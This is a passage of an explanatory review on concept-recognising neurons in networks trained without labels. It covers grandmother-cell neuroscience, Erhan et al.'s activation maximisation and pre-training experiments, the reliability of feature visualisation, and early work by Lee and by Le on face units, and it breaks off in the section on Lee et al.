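# Concept-recognising neurons in networks trained without labels: from Erhan et al. and Le et al. to present-day interpretability

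## What is a concept-recognising neuron, and why look for one in a network trained without labels?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small computing elements, called units or neurons, whose settings are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer. A concept-recognising neuron is a single unit that becomes active when the input contains something people have a word for, such as a face, a cat or a favourable opinion, and is mostly inactive otherwise. Researchers have found such neurons even in networks trained without any information about what the examples showed. The best-known case is in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012), which reported units for faces, cat faces and human bodies in a network trained only on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos.

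Such findings matter to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. If networks form these neurons without labels, someone who wants to know whether a model represents a given concept can start by looking for a neuron that responds to it.

### Units, activations and thresholds

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. One common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. For example, a unit with three inputs might have the weights 2, −1 and 1, and the constant −1. For the inputs 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, the sum is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.1, so the activation is 1.1. For the inputs 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the sum is −1.3, so the activation is 0.

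In a network that processes pictures, the first inputs are the brightness values of pixels. Units that work side by side form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A unit several layers up therefore responds to combinations of combinations of pixels, which is how it could come to respond to something as complicated as a cat. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers.

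A unit's activation is a number, so turning it into a yes-or-no answer to "is there a cat in this picture?" requires a threshold. Every activation above the threshold counts as a "yes". Suppose four pictures of cats give a unit the activations 3.1, 2.4, 1.9 and 0.4, and six other pictures give 2.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0. Which pictures count as a "yes" depends on where we set the threshold.

| Threshold | Cats flagged (hit rate) | Other pictures flagged (false-alarm rate) |
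|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 1.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 |

No threshold gets all ten right, because one cat leaves the unit nearly silent and one picture without a cat excites it.

Training sets a network's weights, which start at random values. It runs examples through the network, measures an error, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. In training with labels, a person has supplied the right answer for each example, and the error is the gap between that answer and the network's output. AlexNet, an influential image classifier, is trained this way, and its last layer has 1,000 units, one for each category in the labels (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*).

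When a network is trained without labels, its error is computed from the data alone and has no term for a concept such as "cat". An autoencoder turns its input x into a code, which is a list of activations in a hidden layer, and then produces a reconstruction x̂ from that code. The error is the sum of the squared differences between x̂ and x, pixel by pixel. The code must be restricted in some way, because a network with enough units could simply copy its input. The designer may allow fewer units in the code than there are pixels, or add a penalty when too many units are active at once. Other networks learn to predict the next part of their data, such as the next character of a text.

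### Selectivity, detection and use

Someone who reports a "cat neuron" may be claiming that the unit is selective for cats, that it detects them, or that the network uses it. People often confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

Selectivity is the weakest. The invented unit above is selective because it averages 1.95 on cats and 0.53 on everything else. Showing this for a real unit requires its activations on many examples of the concept and on many other inputs, including ones that resemble the concept. A gallery of the few pictures that excite the unit most is not enough, because all of them could be cats even if hundreds of other cats barely activate it. The choice of comparison pictures also matters. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland (2010) discuss a cell in a monkey's brain that responded strongly to one face out of 27. They point out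 that without systematic variations of that face, nobody can tell whether the cell responded to the whole face or to a part of it that was rare among the other 26.

Judging how well a unit detects a concept requires both its hit rate and its false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, preferably on pictures that were not used to choose the unit or the threshold. A selective unit can still be a poor detector. Gale and colleagues found that the most selective hidden units they examined in AlexNet missed many members of their category, raised many false alarms, or both.

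Neither kind of evidence shows that the network uses the unit. Later layers may give a detector a weight near zero. Plaut and McClelland make a similar point about the eye: the retina holds all the information needed to recognise an object, but it cannot recognise anything alone. To show that the network uses a unit, a researcher has to intervene. The simplest way is ablation, which means switching the unit off and seeing what the network can no longer do. Plaut and McClelland give the example of a hand-built model of reading with units for strokes, letters and whole words. Deleting the unit for "time" stops the model from treating that string as a word, though it reads other words as before.

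In trained networks, turning off one unit rarely removes a whole concept. *What One Neuron Knows*, a summary of experiments led by David Bau at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that turning off a single tree-related unit in a picture-generating network made it produce 53.3 percent fewer trees. This is good evidence that the network used the unit to produce trees, but about half the trees remained, so other units must have contributed. Selectivity and importance also do not always go together. Gale and colleagues recount a dispute in which one group held that selective units play an important part in identifying objects, while another found that highly selective units were not especially important to their networks' performance.

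### What the absence of labels adds

A "cat" unit in the last layer of a network trained to output "cat" is unsurprising, because the designer put it there and training made it respond to cats. A cat unit in a hidden layer of the same network is a little more interesting, but training on the labels still pushed the network to separate cats from everything else.

If a cat unit appears in a network trained only to rebuild or predict its data, labels can't explain it, so the data and the training method were enough to produce it. Le and colleagues suggested from their result that a baby could, in principle, learn to group faces together because it has seen many of them, without a teacher or reward. They also had a practical motive, since large labelled collections are expensive and for many problems do not exist.

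"Without labels" means that the training error doesn't use labels, but people can still influence what the network learns in other ways, such as by choosing the data. Le and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network learned a face detector from unlabelled pictures, all of which were aligned photographs of faces. They count this as a degree of supervision, which is reasonable because whoever selected the pictures had already separated faces from other images.

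Researchers also use labels after training, because an autoencoder has thousands of hidden units and none of them is named. Le and colleagues found their face unit by running a labelled collection of faces and other objects through the trained network, scoring every neuron on it, and reporting the best one. The labels played no part in training the unit, but the researchers used them to select it, and "face" is their description of it. A unit that responds to pale ovals with two dark spots might be given the same name if the test were easy enough.

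### The search for such cells in brains

Neuroscientists studied single cells long before anyone could train large networks. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, recorded from individual cells in forty anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. For each cell they mapped the receptive field, the region of the retina where light can influence the cell's firing. They classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple". The receptive fields of these cells consisted of parallel strips, and light raised the cell's firing in some strips and suppressed it in others. The best stationary stimulus was a slit of light or an edge at the right position and angle, and rotating it by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 cells were "complex", and some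 of them responded to a slit of the right orientation at a range of positions. A face cell would also need to respond selectively to a pattern while tolerating changes in its position, but on a much larger scale.

*The Value of Failure in Science* traces the phrase "grandmother cell" to a humorous story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told in a lecture at MIT in 1969. In the story, a surgeon cures a patient of his troublesome mother by removing the brain cells that encode her, then moves on to grandmothers. At about the same time, Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed a similar idea, calling the cells "gnostic". The rival view is that the brain uses a distributed code, which represents each person or object by a pattern of activity across many cells, with each cell taking part in many patterns.

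The most famous evidence on the question comes from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They studied eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, to find where the seizures began. In a first session, they showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, buildings, animals and objects, and noted which ones made any cell respond. In a later session, they showed three to eight different views of each celebrity, building, animal or object that had produced a response, presenting each picture six times for one second each time.

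The electrodes picked up 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small groups of cells that the recording could not separate. A signal counted as responding to a picture if it produced at least two spikes and rose more than five standard deviations above the background. By this strict criterion, 132 signals responded to at least one picture, and on average each of these responded to only 2.8 percent of the pictures. The team then treated each of the 132 signals as a detector for a person or thing, lowered the response threshold step by step, and plotted hit rate against false-alarm rate. The area under the curve is 1 if every picture of that person or thing drew a stronger response than every other picture, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. For 51 of the 132 signals, the area was larger than for all 99 comparison sets of randomly chosen pictures, and the median area among those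 51 was 0.94.

The comparison somewhat favours the tested signals, because the team tested a signal on a person only after at least one picture of that person had produced a response, and the random sets were not selected this way. This selection cannot explain much of the result, though, because with seven pictures of a person, one strong response and six random ones would give an area of only about 0.57.

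One cell fired at all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and at almost none of the others in a set of 87. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and her written name. No shared visual feature could explain that response. A group of cells responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House.

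Quian Quiroga and colleagues declined to call these grandmother cells. Some of the signals responded to more than one person or object, and half an hour of testing covers a tiny part of what a patient could recognise. They also reasoned that if each cell responded to only one of all the things a person knows, the team would have been unlikely to find pictures that triggered so many cells using a set of about ninety.

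Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this into an estimate. Let a be the fraction of all stimuli to which a cell responds. Show the cell S pictures and count s responses. If every value of a was equally likely beforehand, its probability density afterwards is

(S + 1) · C(S, s) · aˢ · (1 − a)ˢ⁻ˢ′, with the last exponent standing for S − s,

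where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. For one response in 100 pictures this curve peaks at 1 percent and has a mean of about 2 percent. So a cell that looks perfectly exclusive on 100 pictures could easily respond to a hundred things in the life of someone who recognises 10,000. Waydo and colleagues pooled 34 recording sessions, counted the silent cells too, and arrived at a mean of 0.54 percent. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each cell responds to some 50 to 150 of them, and a typical object activates about five million cells. They treat the percentage as an upper bound, since electrodes miss silent cells and the pictures were of familiar things.

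Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, thinks critics of the grandmother cell have dismissed a version of the theory that nobody holds. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he says the theory covers only familiar categories. On his account, a cell responds most strongly to one category and more weakly to similar ones, and recognition occurs when its firing passes a threshold, so weak responses to other things don't count against the theory. Plaut and McClelland reply that nobody can show that a cell responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. They also reject Bowers's suggestion that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all be views of the same person, because if each cell responded to one entity, a response rate of 0.2 percent would mean that the patient's whole world could contain only 500 entities.

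On this evidence, the one-to-one reading looks unlikely, and a sparse code, in which each cell responds to a small fraction of things, looks well supported. Later observations are consistent with a sparse code. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. An association in memory explains this better than any likeness between their faces. Researchers still disagree about what such cells encode. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, argue that the cells tend to carry no information about sensory features, whereas Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, argue for a code based on visual features.

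Artificial networks remove part of the difficulty, because a researcher can record every unit and show it a million pictures. But the recordings from patients aren't evidence about learning without labels, because the patients had often heard and read Halle Berry's name alongside her face, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues suspect that such associations produced the responses.

### Edges from unlabelled photographs

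The evidence that useful units can arise from unlabelled data came from a computer model of the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had described. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, started from the assumption that a small patch of a photograph, I, is a weighted sum of basic patterns φᵢ, with weights aᵢ that change from patch to patch. Their procedure looked for the patterns that minimise

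E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ),

where the first sum runs over the pixels. The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second is a penalty on activity, λ sets its importance, and σ is a scaling constant. One choice for the penalty was S(x) = log(1 + x²), which favours codes that concentrate activity in few weights. With σ = 1, two weights of 1 cost 2 log 2, or about 1.39, while a single weight of √2, with the same total of squares, costs log 3, or about 1.10.

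For each patch, the learning procedure found the best weights for the current patterns, and after every hundred patches it adjusted the patterns slightly to lower the average loss. This method is closely related to the autoencoder, but it finds the weights by solving a small optimisation problem for each patch, whereas an autoencoder computes them with an encoding layer.

The data were 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest, filtered beforehand to balance coarse and fine detail. The 192 patterns started as random noise. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all of them had become small bars and edges, each with its own position, orientation and scale. They resembled the receptive fields of simple cells reasonably well but were somewhat stubbier, with a length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 2 in the animals.

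The edges depended on sparseness as well as on the photographs. Principal-components analysis is a standard method that also seeks an efficient description of the data, but it has no sparseness penalty. It gives patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly don't resemble what any known cell responds to. The edges appeared when the procedure had to preserve the picture with few active elements.

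Detecting an edge is much simpler than detecting a face. Olshausen and Field said that their model did not account for complex cells or for cells at later stages of the visual system. Le and colleagues, who name this work as a strong influence on their own, attribute the limit to shallowness, since a single-layer method typically captures little beyond edges and simple invariances. Stacking several layers was the natural thing to try, but a unit far from the pixels has no receptive field that one can simply print and look at.

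## What did Erhan et al. show about the units of pre-trained networks?

A researcher can display the pixel weights of a first-layer unit as an image, but units in higher layers have weights on other units. Dumitru Erhan and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal looked for a way to visualise these higher units in networks trained without labels.

Erhan et al. reported their results in two works that people often cite as one. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a technical report (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), compares three ways of picturing what a unit responds to. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, a journal paper (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010), tries to explain why networks classify digits better when they are first trained without labels, and pictures of units are a small part of it. Erhan, Courville and colleagues (2010) also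 published a shorter conference paper with the same title as the journal paper.

### Training one layer at a time

Until 2006, researchers had little success in training networks with many fully connected layers. When all the weights start at random, the lower layers have to learn to supply useful input to upper layers that are still changing. Geoffrey Hinton and his co-workers avoided this problem by training the layers one at a time, without labels. The researcher trains the first layer on the data, freezes its weights, and uses its activations as the training data for the second layer, and so on upwards. After this pre-training, the researcher adds an output layer and fine-tunes the whole network with labels.

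The Montréal group worked with two versions of the method. A stacked denoising autoencoder is a pile of autoencoders that learn to repair damaged inputs. For each example x, the training procedure makes a damaged copy C(x), for instance by turning a random subset of pixels black or white. It then computes a code h and a reconstruction x̂,

h = sigmoid(b + W·C(x)), x̂ = sigmoid(c + Wᵀh),

where W holds the weights, b and c are constants, and sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The error compares x̂ with the undamaged x. A layer that simply copied its input would copy the damage too, so it has to learn which pixels tend to go together, even if it has more units than there are pixels.

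A deep belief net is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. In the basic version, every pixel and every hidden unit is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and each combination of pixels x and hidden units h has a probability proportional to exp(hᵀWx + bᵀx + cᵀh). A combination is probable if large positive weights connect the hidden units that are on to the pixels that are on. Training adjusts the weights to make the training pictures more probable. Given a picture, hidden unit i is on with probability sigmoid(cᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ). An ordinary network layer does the same calculation, so the trained weights can serve as the lower layers of a classifier. A deep belief net can also run in reverse to generate pictures, which a stack of autoencoders can't readily do.

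### Finding the input that excites a unit most

Erhan and colleagues saw several problems with the obvious way to learn what a higher unit does, which is to run many pictures through the network and look at the ones that excite the unit most. It is unclear how many pictures to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each picture matters. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the methods that grew out of Erhan et al.'s report, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch.

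The alternative in the 2009 report was to search among all possible inputs, including ones that no camera ever took. If h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit for the input x, activation maximisation looks for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here ‖x‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Erhan et al. used the unit's weighted sum, before the sigmoid, as h(x). For a first-layer unit, the norm has to be fixed because doubling the input doubles the weighted part of the sum, so the search could otherwise keep increasing h(x) forever.

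For example, a unit with two inputs, weights 3 and 4, and no constant has the activation 3x₁ + 4x₂. Among inputs of norm 1, (1, 0) gives 3, (0, 1) gives 4, and (0.71, 0.71) gives about 4.95. The largest activation comes from (0.6, 0.8), which gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. This input is the pair of weights divided by its length, 5. The same holds for any number of pixels, because a weighted sum of inputs with a fixed norm is largest when the input points in the same direction as the weights. So for a first-layer unit, activation maximisation produces the familiar picture of the weights.

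For a second-layer unit, no such formula exists. Leaving out the constants, its activation is h(x) = Σₖ vₖ sigmoid(wₖ·x), where wₖ is the list of pixel weights of first-layer unit k (its filter) and vₖ is the weight of the connection from that unit. The gradient, which gives the rate at which h changes with each pixel, is

∂h/∂x = Σₖ vₖ sₖ(1 − sₖ) wₖ, with sₖ = sigmoid(wₖ·x).

Each filter is therefore weighted by its connection and by the factor sₖ(1 − sₖ), which is 0.25 when the first-layer unit is halfway on and close to zero when it is fully on or off. Suppose two first-layer units have the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the connections 2 and 1. At the input (0, 0), the gradient is (0.5, 0.25), so the first pixel matters twice as much as the second. At (3, 0), the first unit is already at 0.95 and can rise little further. The gradient there is about (0.09, 0.25), so brightening the second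 pixel now has more effect.

Erhan et al. used gradient ascent, starting from an image of random pixel values between 0 and 1. They computed the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, moved the image a little in that direction, rescaled it to the average norm of the training images, and repeated these steps until the activation hardly rose any more. The network's weights stayed fixed throughout.

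Erhan et al. compared this with a simpler technique from Honglak Lee and co-workers, which adds up the filters of the layer below, each multiplied by the weight of its connection to the unit. In the example, the sum is (2, 1) for every input, because it leaves out the factor sₖ(1 − sₖ) and so ignores the saturation of the lower units. The technique also requires choosing how many filters to include, and Erhan et al. chose 100 by eye.

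Their other new technique works only for deep belief nets. It holds one unit at 1, randomly samples states of the rest of the net that are probable given that unit, and generates pictures from them. The average of many such pictures represents the unit. These averages differed from the results of activation maximisation, though the two would agree if nearly all the pictures were the same. For second-layer units in a net trained on digits, the averages looked like a digit or two digits on top of each other, while activation maximisation gave sharper patterns that looked more like parts of images. The weighted sums of filters seemed to show only portions of those patterns.

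Erhan and colleagues had no objective measure for choosing among the three, but they gave a good reason to doubt that the digit-like averages show what single units respond to. All the other units in the network also help to produce each generated picture. The average for a unit that responds only to a loop could therefore look like a whole 6, because the other units would add the stem.

### Nine random starts

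The group tried this on two datasets. The first had 2.5 million images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, made by slightly deforming the digits of MNIST, a standard collection. The second had 100,000 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from the nature photographs that Olshausen and Field had used. For each unit, they ran the search from nine random starting images and kept the result with the highest activation.

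Most of the starting points led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. Erhan et al. had expected the searches to end in different places, since the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of hundreds of pixels and could have many separate peaks. They wrote that either they had been lucky every time or each of these units had close to a single peak. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units and, after correcting for units that respond to very many patterns, found that a pattern mostly excited the unit it came from.

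Some of the third-layer patterns for digits looked like "pseudo-digits". For the nature patches, some second- and third-layer units in the autoencoders seemed to respond to corners, and second-layer units in the deep belief net seemed to respond to gratings. One deep belief net had first-layer filters so unlike the usual edges that the group would have dismissed it as a bad model of the photographs if they had not seen the more orderly patterns in its second layer.

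The agreement among the nine starts is weaker evidence for a single peak than it seems, because the starts were already similar. All nine were images of uniform random noise, and two such images have the same average grey. Their cosine similarity is about 0.75, where 1 means that two images point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. Nguyen and colleagues report that searches from different random images often converge even when a unit responds to several distinct kinds of thing. One face unit in a later image classifier responded to both human and lion faces, and nine searches that all produced a human face would miss its response to lions.

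The result also didn't hold for slightly larger photographs. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on a single picture, and averaging the generated pictures no longer produced anything meaningful. The number of pixels can't explain this, since the digits have 784 and these patches only 400. Erhan and colleagues attributed it to the variety of the images, and suspected that the methods had worked earlier because digits and tiny patches are so simple. They thought it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher unit as images grew. They had more hope for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position. Three years later, Le and colleagues used the same kind of search on a face unit in a network that took images of 200 by 200 pixels.

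The pictured weights of the digit networks came from training without labels, but the group used labels to choose the layer sizes, learning rates and amount of noise. According to a footnote in the report, they fine-tuned candidate networks with labels and kept the settings that gave the fewest classification errors. For the nature patches, they used reconstruction error instead. Only the report's evidence about corners and gratings, not the pseudo-digits, is therefore strictly label-free.

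### Why pre-training helped

By 2010, many groups had found that pre-trained networks classified better, but most had trained only one or a few networks. In the 2010 paper, Erhan and colleagues trained networks with one to five hidden layers on the original MNIST collection, which has 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. They first tuned half a dozen settings separately for each kind of network, then repeated the training from up to 400 sets of random starting weights.

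With pre-training, the error on the test digits fell steadily from one hidden layer to four, then rose at five. Without it, the error rose beyond two layers, the results varied more between random starts as layers were added, and networks with five layers could not be trained effectively.

Erhan et al. first suspected that pre-training merely leaves the weights at a more convenient size. To test this, they recorded how often each weight value occurred in a pre-trained layer, then drew new weights at random with the same frequencies. The new weights had the same distribution of sizes but none of the learned patterns.

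| Starting weights | Test error, one hidden layer | Test error, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.81% | 1.77% |
| Random, with the sizes of pre-trained weights | 1.94% | 1.69% |
| Pre-trained | 1.41% | 1.37% |

The sizes of the weights explain little of the gain from pre-training. In a network with one hidden layer, pre-training reduced errors by about 40 per 10,000 digits. Starting from weights of similar size but without the learned pattern did not reduce errors.

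That left two explanations. The optimisation explanation is that pre-training starts the network where fine-tuning can reach a lower error on the training examples. The regularisation explanation is that pre-training restricts the network to solutions that work better on new examples, even if they fit the training examples less well. Erhan and colleagues favoured regularisation. When they compared networks at the same training error, the pre-trained ones did better on the test digits. Pre-training also hurt networks with very small layers, which makes sense if it restricts networks that have little spare capacity. Penalising large weights, a standard form of regularisation, helped far less than pre-training.

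Erhan et al. expressed the idea as a probability distribution over weights. Fine-tuning reduces the error from wherever it starts, so the space of possible weights divides into regions, each leading to its own end point. Suppose there are only two regions, each of volume 1, and a random start is equally likely to land in either. The negative logarithm of the probability acts as a penalty, which is 0.69 for both regions. If pre-training lands in the first region nine times out of ten, the penalty becomes 0.11 for the first and 2.30 for the second. Pre-training therefore has the effect of adding a penalty to the training error, although the error contains no such term. They offered this only as an illustration, since nobody can calculate the volumes and probabilities for a real network.

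An experiment with ten million deformed digits complicated the regularisation account. A standard regulariser matters less as data accumulates, because the data increasingly determine the solution. But the advantage of pre-training did not fade, and a pre-trained network with one hidden layer even had a lower error on its training examples, as the optimisation account predicts. Erhan and colleagues acknowledged this, and proposed that early examples steer a network into a region that later training can't leave. To support this, they replaced one million of the ten million examples at a time and measured how much the finished network's outputs changed. Replacing early examples generally had more effect than replacing later ones, apart from the very last, and pre-training reduced the effect. In the conference paper, they likewise say that pre-training acts mainly as a regulariser, but call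 the picture with unlimited data "somewhat more nuanced".

If this is right, the features a network learns before it sees any labels can largely determine which features it ends up with. The benefit of pre-training for classification also depends on whether the structure of the images is related to the labels, and this condition is relevant to why concept units form.

### Strokes, parts and whole digits

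Erhan et al. (2010) used activation maximisation to see what the units had learned in pre-training. In a deep belief net trained on the deformed digits, first-layer units seemed to respond to strokes, second-layer units to parts of digits, and third-layer units to whole digits. They then fine-tuned the net with labels for 7.5 million updates and repeated the activation maximisation. The new images looked almost the same as the old ones, with the largest changes in the third layer. In a network trained only with labels, the first layer still had localised patterns, but the second and third layers were harder to interpret.

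This is an early sign that training without labels can produce units for things people have names for, and that labels may add little to them afterwards, but the evidence is quite weak. The comparison rests on how the pictures looked to the people who made them, and a unit can respond very selectively to something that makes an ugly picture. The group didn't run digits through the network to check, for example, how many 4s a "4" unit responded to and how many 9s it responded to by mistake. They suggested measuring how much each unit's activation tells about the category of the image, but left that for future work. The third-layer patterns were described as resembling pseudo-digits in 2009, and the units were described as detectors of "entire digits" in 2010, with no test of detection in between.

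Erhan and colleagues warned that a single image cannot represent the whole set of patterns to which a unit responds strongly. A test in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows how much the number of images can matter. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, judged whether the images that most strongly activated a unit shared one coherent feature. Fewer units passed as the number of images rose from 2 to 50, and the results began to settle only at about 20 images.

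A single image also can't show invariance, which is how stable the response is when the input changes. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, a study from the same period, tested this directly by transforming the inputs. Stacked autoencoders trained on natural images became only modestly more invariant with depth, while convolutional deep belief nets became substantially more invariant at each layer.

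### Pre-training goes away and comes back

Layer-by-layer pre-training later fell out of use as researchers learned to train deep networks such as AlexNet directly on large labelled datasets. Pre-training then returned in a different form. Developers train large language models to predict text before adapting them to a task, and in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) describe pre-training a large model and then fine-tuning it as the dominant approach in computer vision. These models train all their layers together, so they keep only the 2006 method's order of pre-training followed by fine-tuning.

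Colin and colleagues also give reason to doubt that pre-training without labels generally makes the upper layers easier to interpret. They studied six vision models: two trained with labels, two (DINOv2 and DINOv3) trained on images alone, and two (CLIP and SigLIP) trained on images paired with text. Since single units often respond to several things, they used sparse autoencoders to extract directions from each model. For each direction, participants saw a synthetic picture, nine strongly activating photographs and maps of where the response occurred. Participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the direction to respond.

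The larger model trained with labels scored 86, DINOv3 79.6 and DINOv2 71, where 50 is chance. But participants were most confident when they described what DINOv2's directions represented, and they also agreed with each other least about those directions. This comparison differs from the one in 2010 in almost every detail, including the size of the networks and the use of directions instead of units, so it doesn't refute what the Montréal group saw in their digit networks. It suggests that their impression was particular to those networks, and that people's sense of having understood a picture is a poor guide to whether they have.

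### Better pictures, and whether to trust them

Researchers kept using activation maximisation after they had moved on from the networks it was invented for. On large image classifiers, however, the plain version usually produces an image like television static, which activates the unit strongly but shows nothing recognisable. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), a naive search for an input that matches a chosen direction, rather than a single unit, still often gives similar high-frequency artefacts.

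The usual remedy is an image prior, a preference for inputs that look like ordinary pictures. The search then maximises h(x) − R(x), where the penalty R(x) is large for unnatural images, such as those with abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Other researchers blur the image slightly at each step, or shift and rotate it so that only robust patterns remain. Nguyen and colleagues describe their own, more radical method, in which a second network G turns a code z of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The search changes z to maximise h(G(z)), so it can only find images that G can produce.

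These pictures are far easier to recognise, but some of what makes them recognisable comes from the prior, not the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises the concern that hand-made penalties may bring in outside biases, and proposes a different method. The method in *VITAL* (2025), which matches the statistics of real images, did well in two user studies, but the paper notes that the field still lacks thorough benchmarks and clear measures for such pictures.

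Neuroscientists have also adopted the technique. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) applies it to networks that predict brain activity, to picture what areas of the human visual cortex respond to. In similar work, *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports face-like pictures for a face-selective area on repeated runs, but the picture with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends picking representative pictures by inspection. Erhan's rule of keeping the picture with the highest activation seems safer for testing whether a unit responds to faces, because a person picking by eye will tend to choose a face-like picture.

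Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images help people predict what a network does. They used a classifier trained with labels and tested its feature maps, which are sets of units that apply the same filter at different positions. Participants saw images that excited a feature map very strongly and others that excited it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images as the guide, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With ordinary photographs from a dataset, they were right 92 percent of the time and answered faster.

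So the synthetic pictures are informative, but less so than the simple method that Erhan's group had set aside. The percentages are probably too high, partly because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of activation. Colin and colleagues found another problem when they repeated this type of test with two other networks. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still scored 60 percent on one network and 53.6 percent on the other, apparently by ruling out whichever new photograph resembled the weakly activating examples. In one condition of the original study, however, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weak ones, so they could not have used this shortcut, and they still scored higher with photographs than with synthetic pictures, 73 percent to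 65.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the picture produced by activation maximisation is entirely misleading about what a unit responds to. They took a unit that responds to feathers and a unit that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during activation maximisation. A new unit copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is synthetic. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a picture of a doughnut. When they did this to the whole last layer of an image classifier, its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

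Such a circuit is unlikely to be built by accident, so they also examined an ordinary classifier. They made a synthetic picture for each category, fed it back into the network, and compared the activations with those for photographs of the same category. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthetic cat resembled those for cat photographs about as little as the activations for photographs of unrelated things did. The similarity rose only in the last third. A synthetic picture may therefore activate the right output through different intermediate processing than photographs of the same category do.

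Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for caution. Two units can have the same best and worst inputs but behave quite differently in between. One might respond only to near copies of its best input, and the other to everything except near copies of its worst. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's activations from these two extremes can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations. The proof concerns the worst case, and the participants who scored 82 percent show that real units are often more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues advise using the pictures, always alongside images from a dataset, to explore a network and form guesses about its units, but not to confirm those guesses.

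## How did Le et al. find units for faces, cats and human bodies?

Erhan et al. had hoped that convolutional networks would cope better with larger images. In the same year, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) at Stanford University obtained face units from a convolutional deep belief net, described in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*. Le and colleagues cite it as an earlier face detector learned without labels. Their own experiment tested whether a network could learn such a detector without the help that Lee's training images gave.

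### Face units from pictures of faces

In Lee's network, each pooling unit summarises a small block of units, such as two by two, that share a filter. At most one unit in the block can be on at a time, and the pooling unit is on whenever one of them is. If an edge moves by a pixel, a different unit in the block may come on, but the pooling unit stays on. The next layer takes its input from the pooling units, so each of its units covers a larger part of the image and tolerates small shifts.

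Lee and colleagues trained the first layer on photographs of natural scenes, which produced edge filters. They then trained two more layers on up to 100 unlabelled photographs from one category of Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. The second-layer filters looked like parts of the object, and the third-layer filters looked like larger combinations of those parts.

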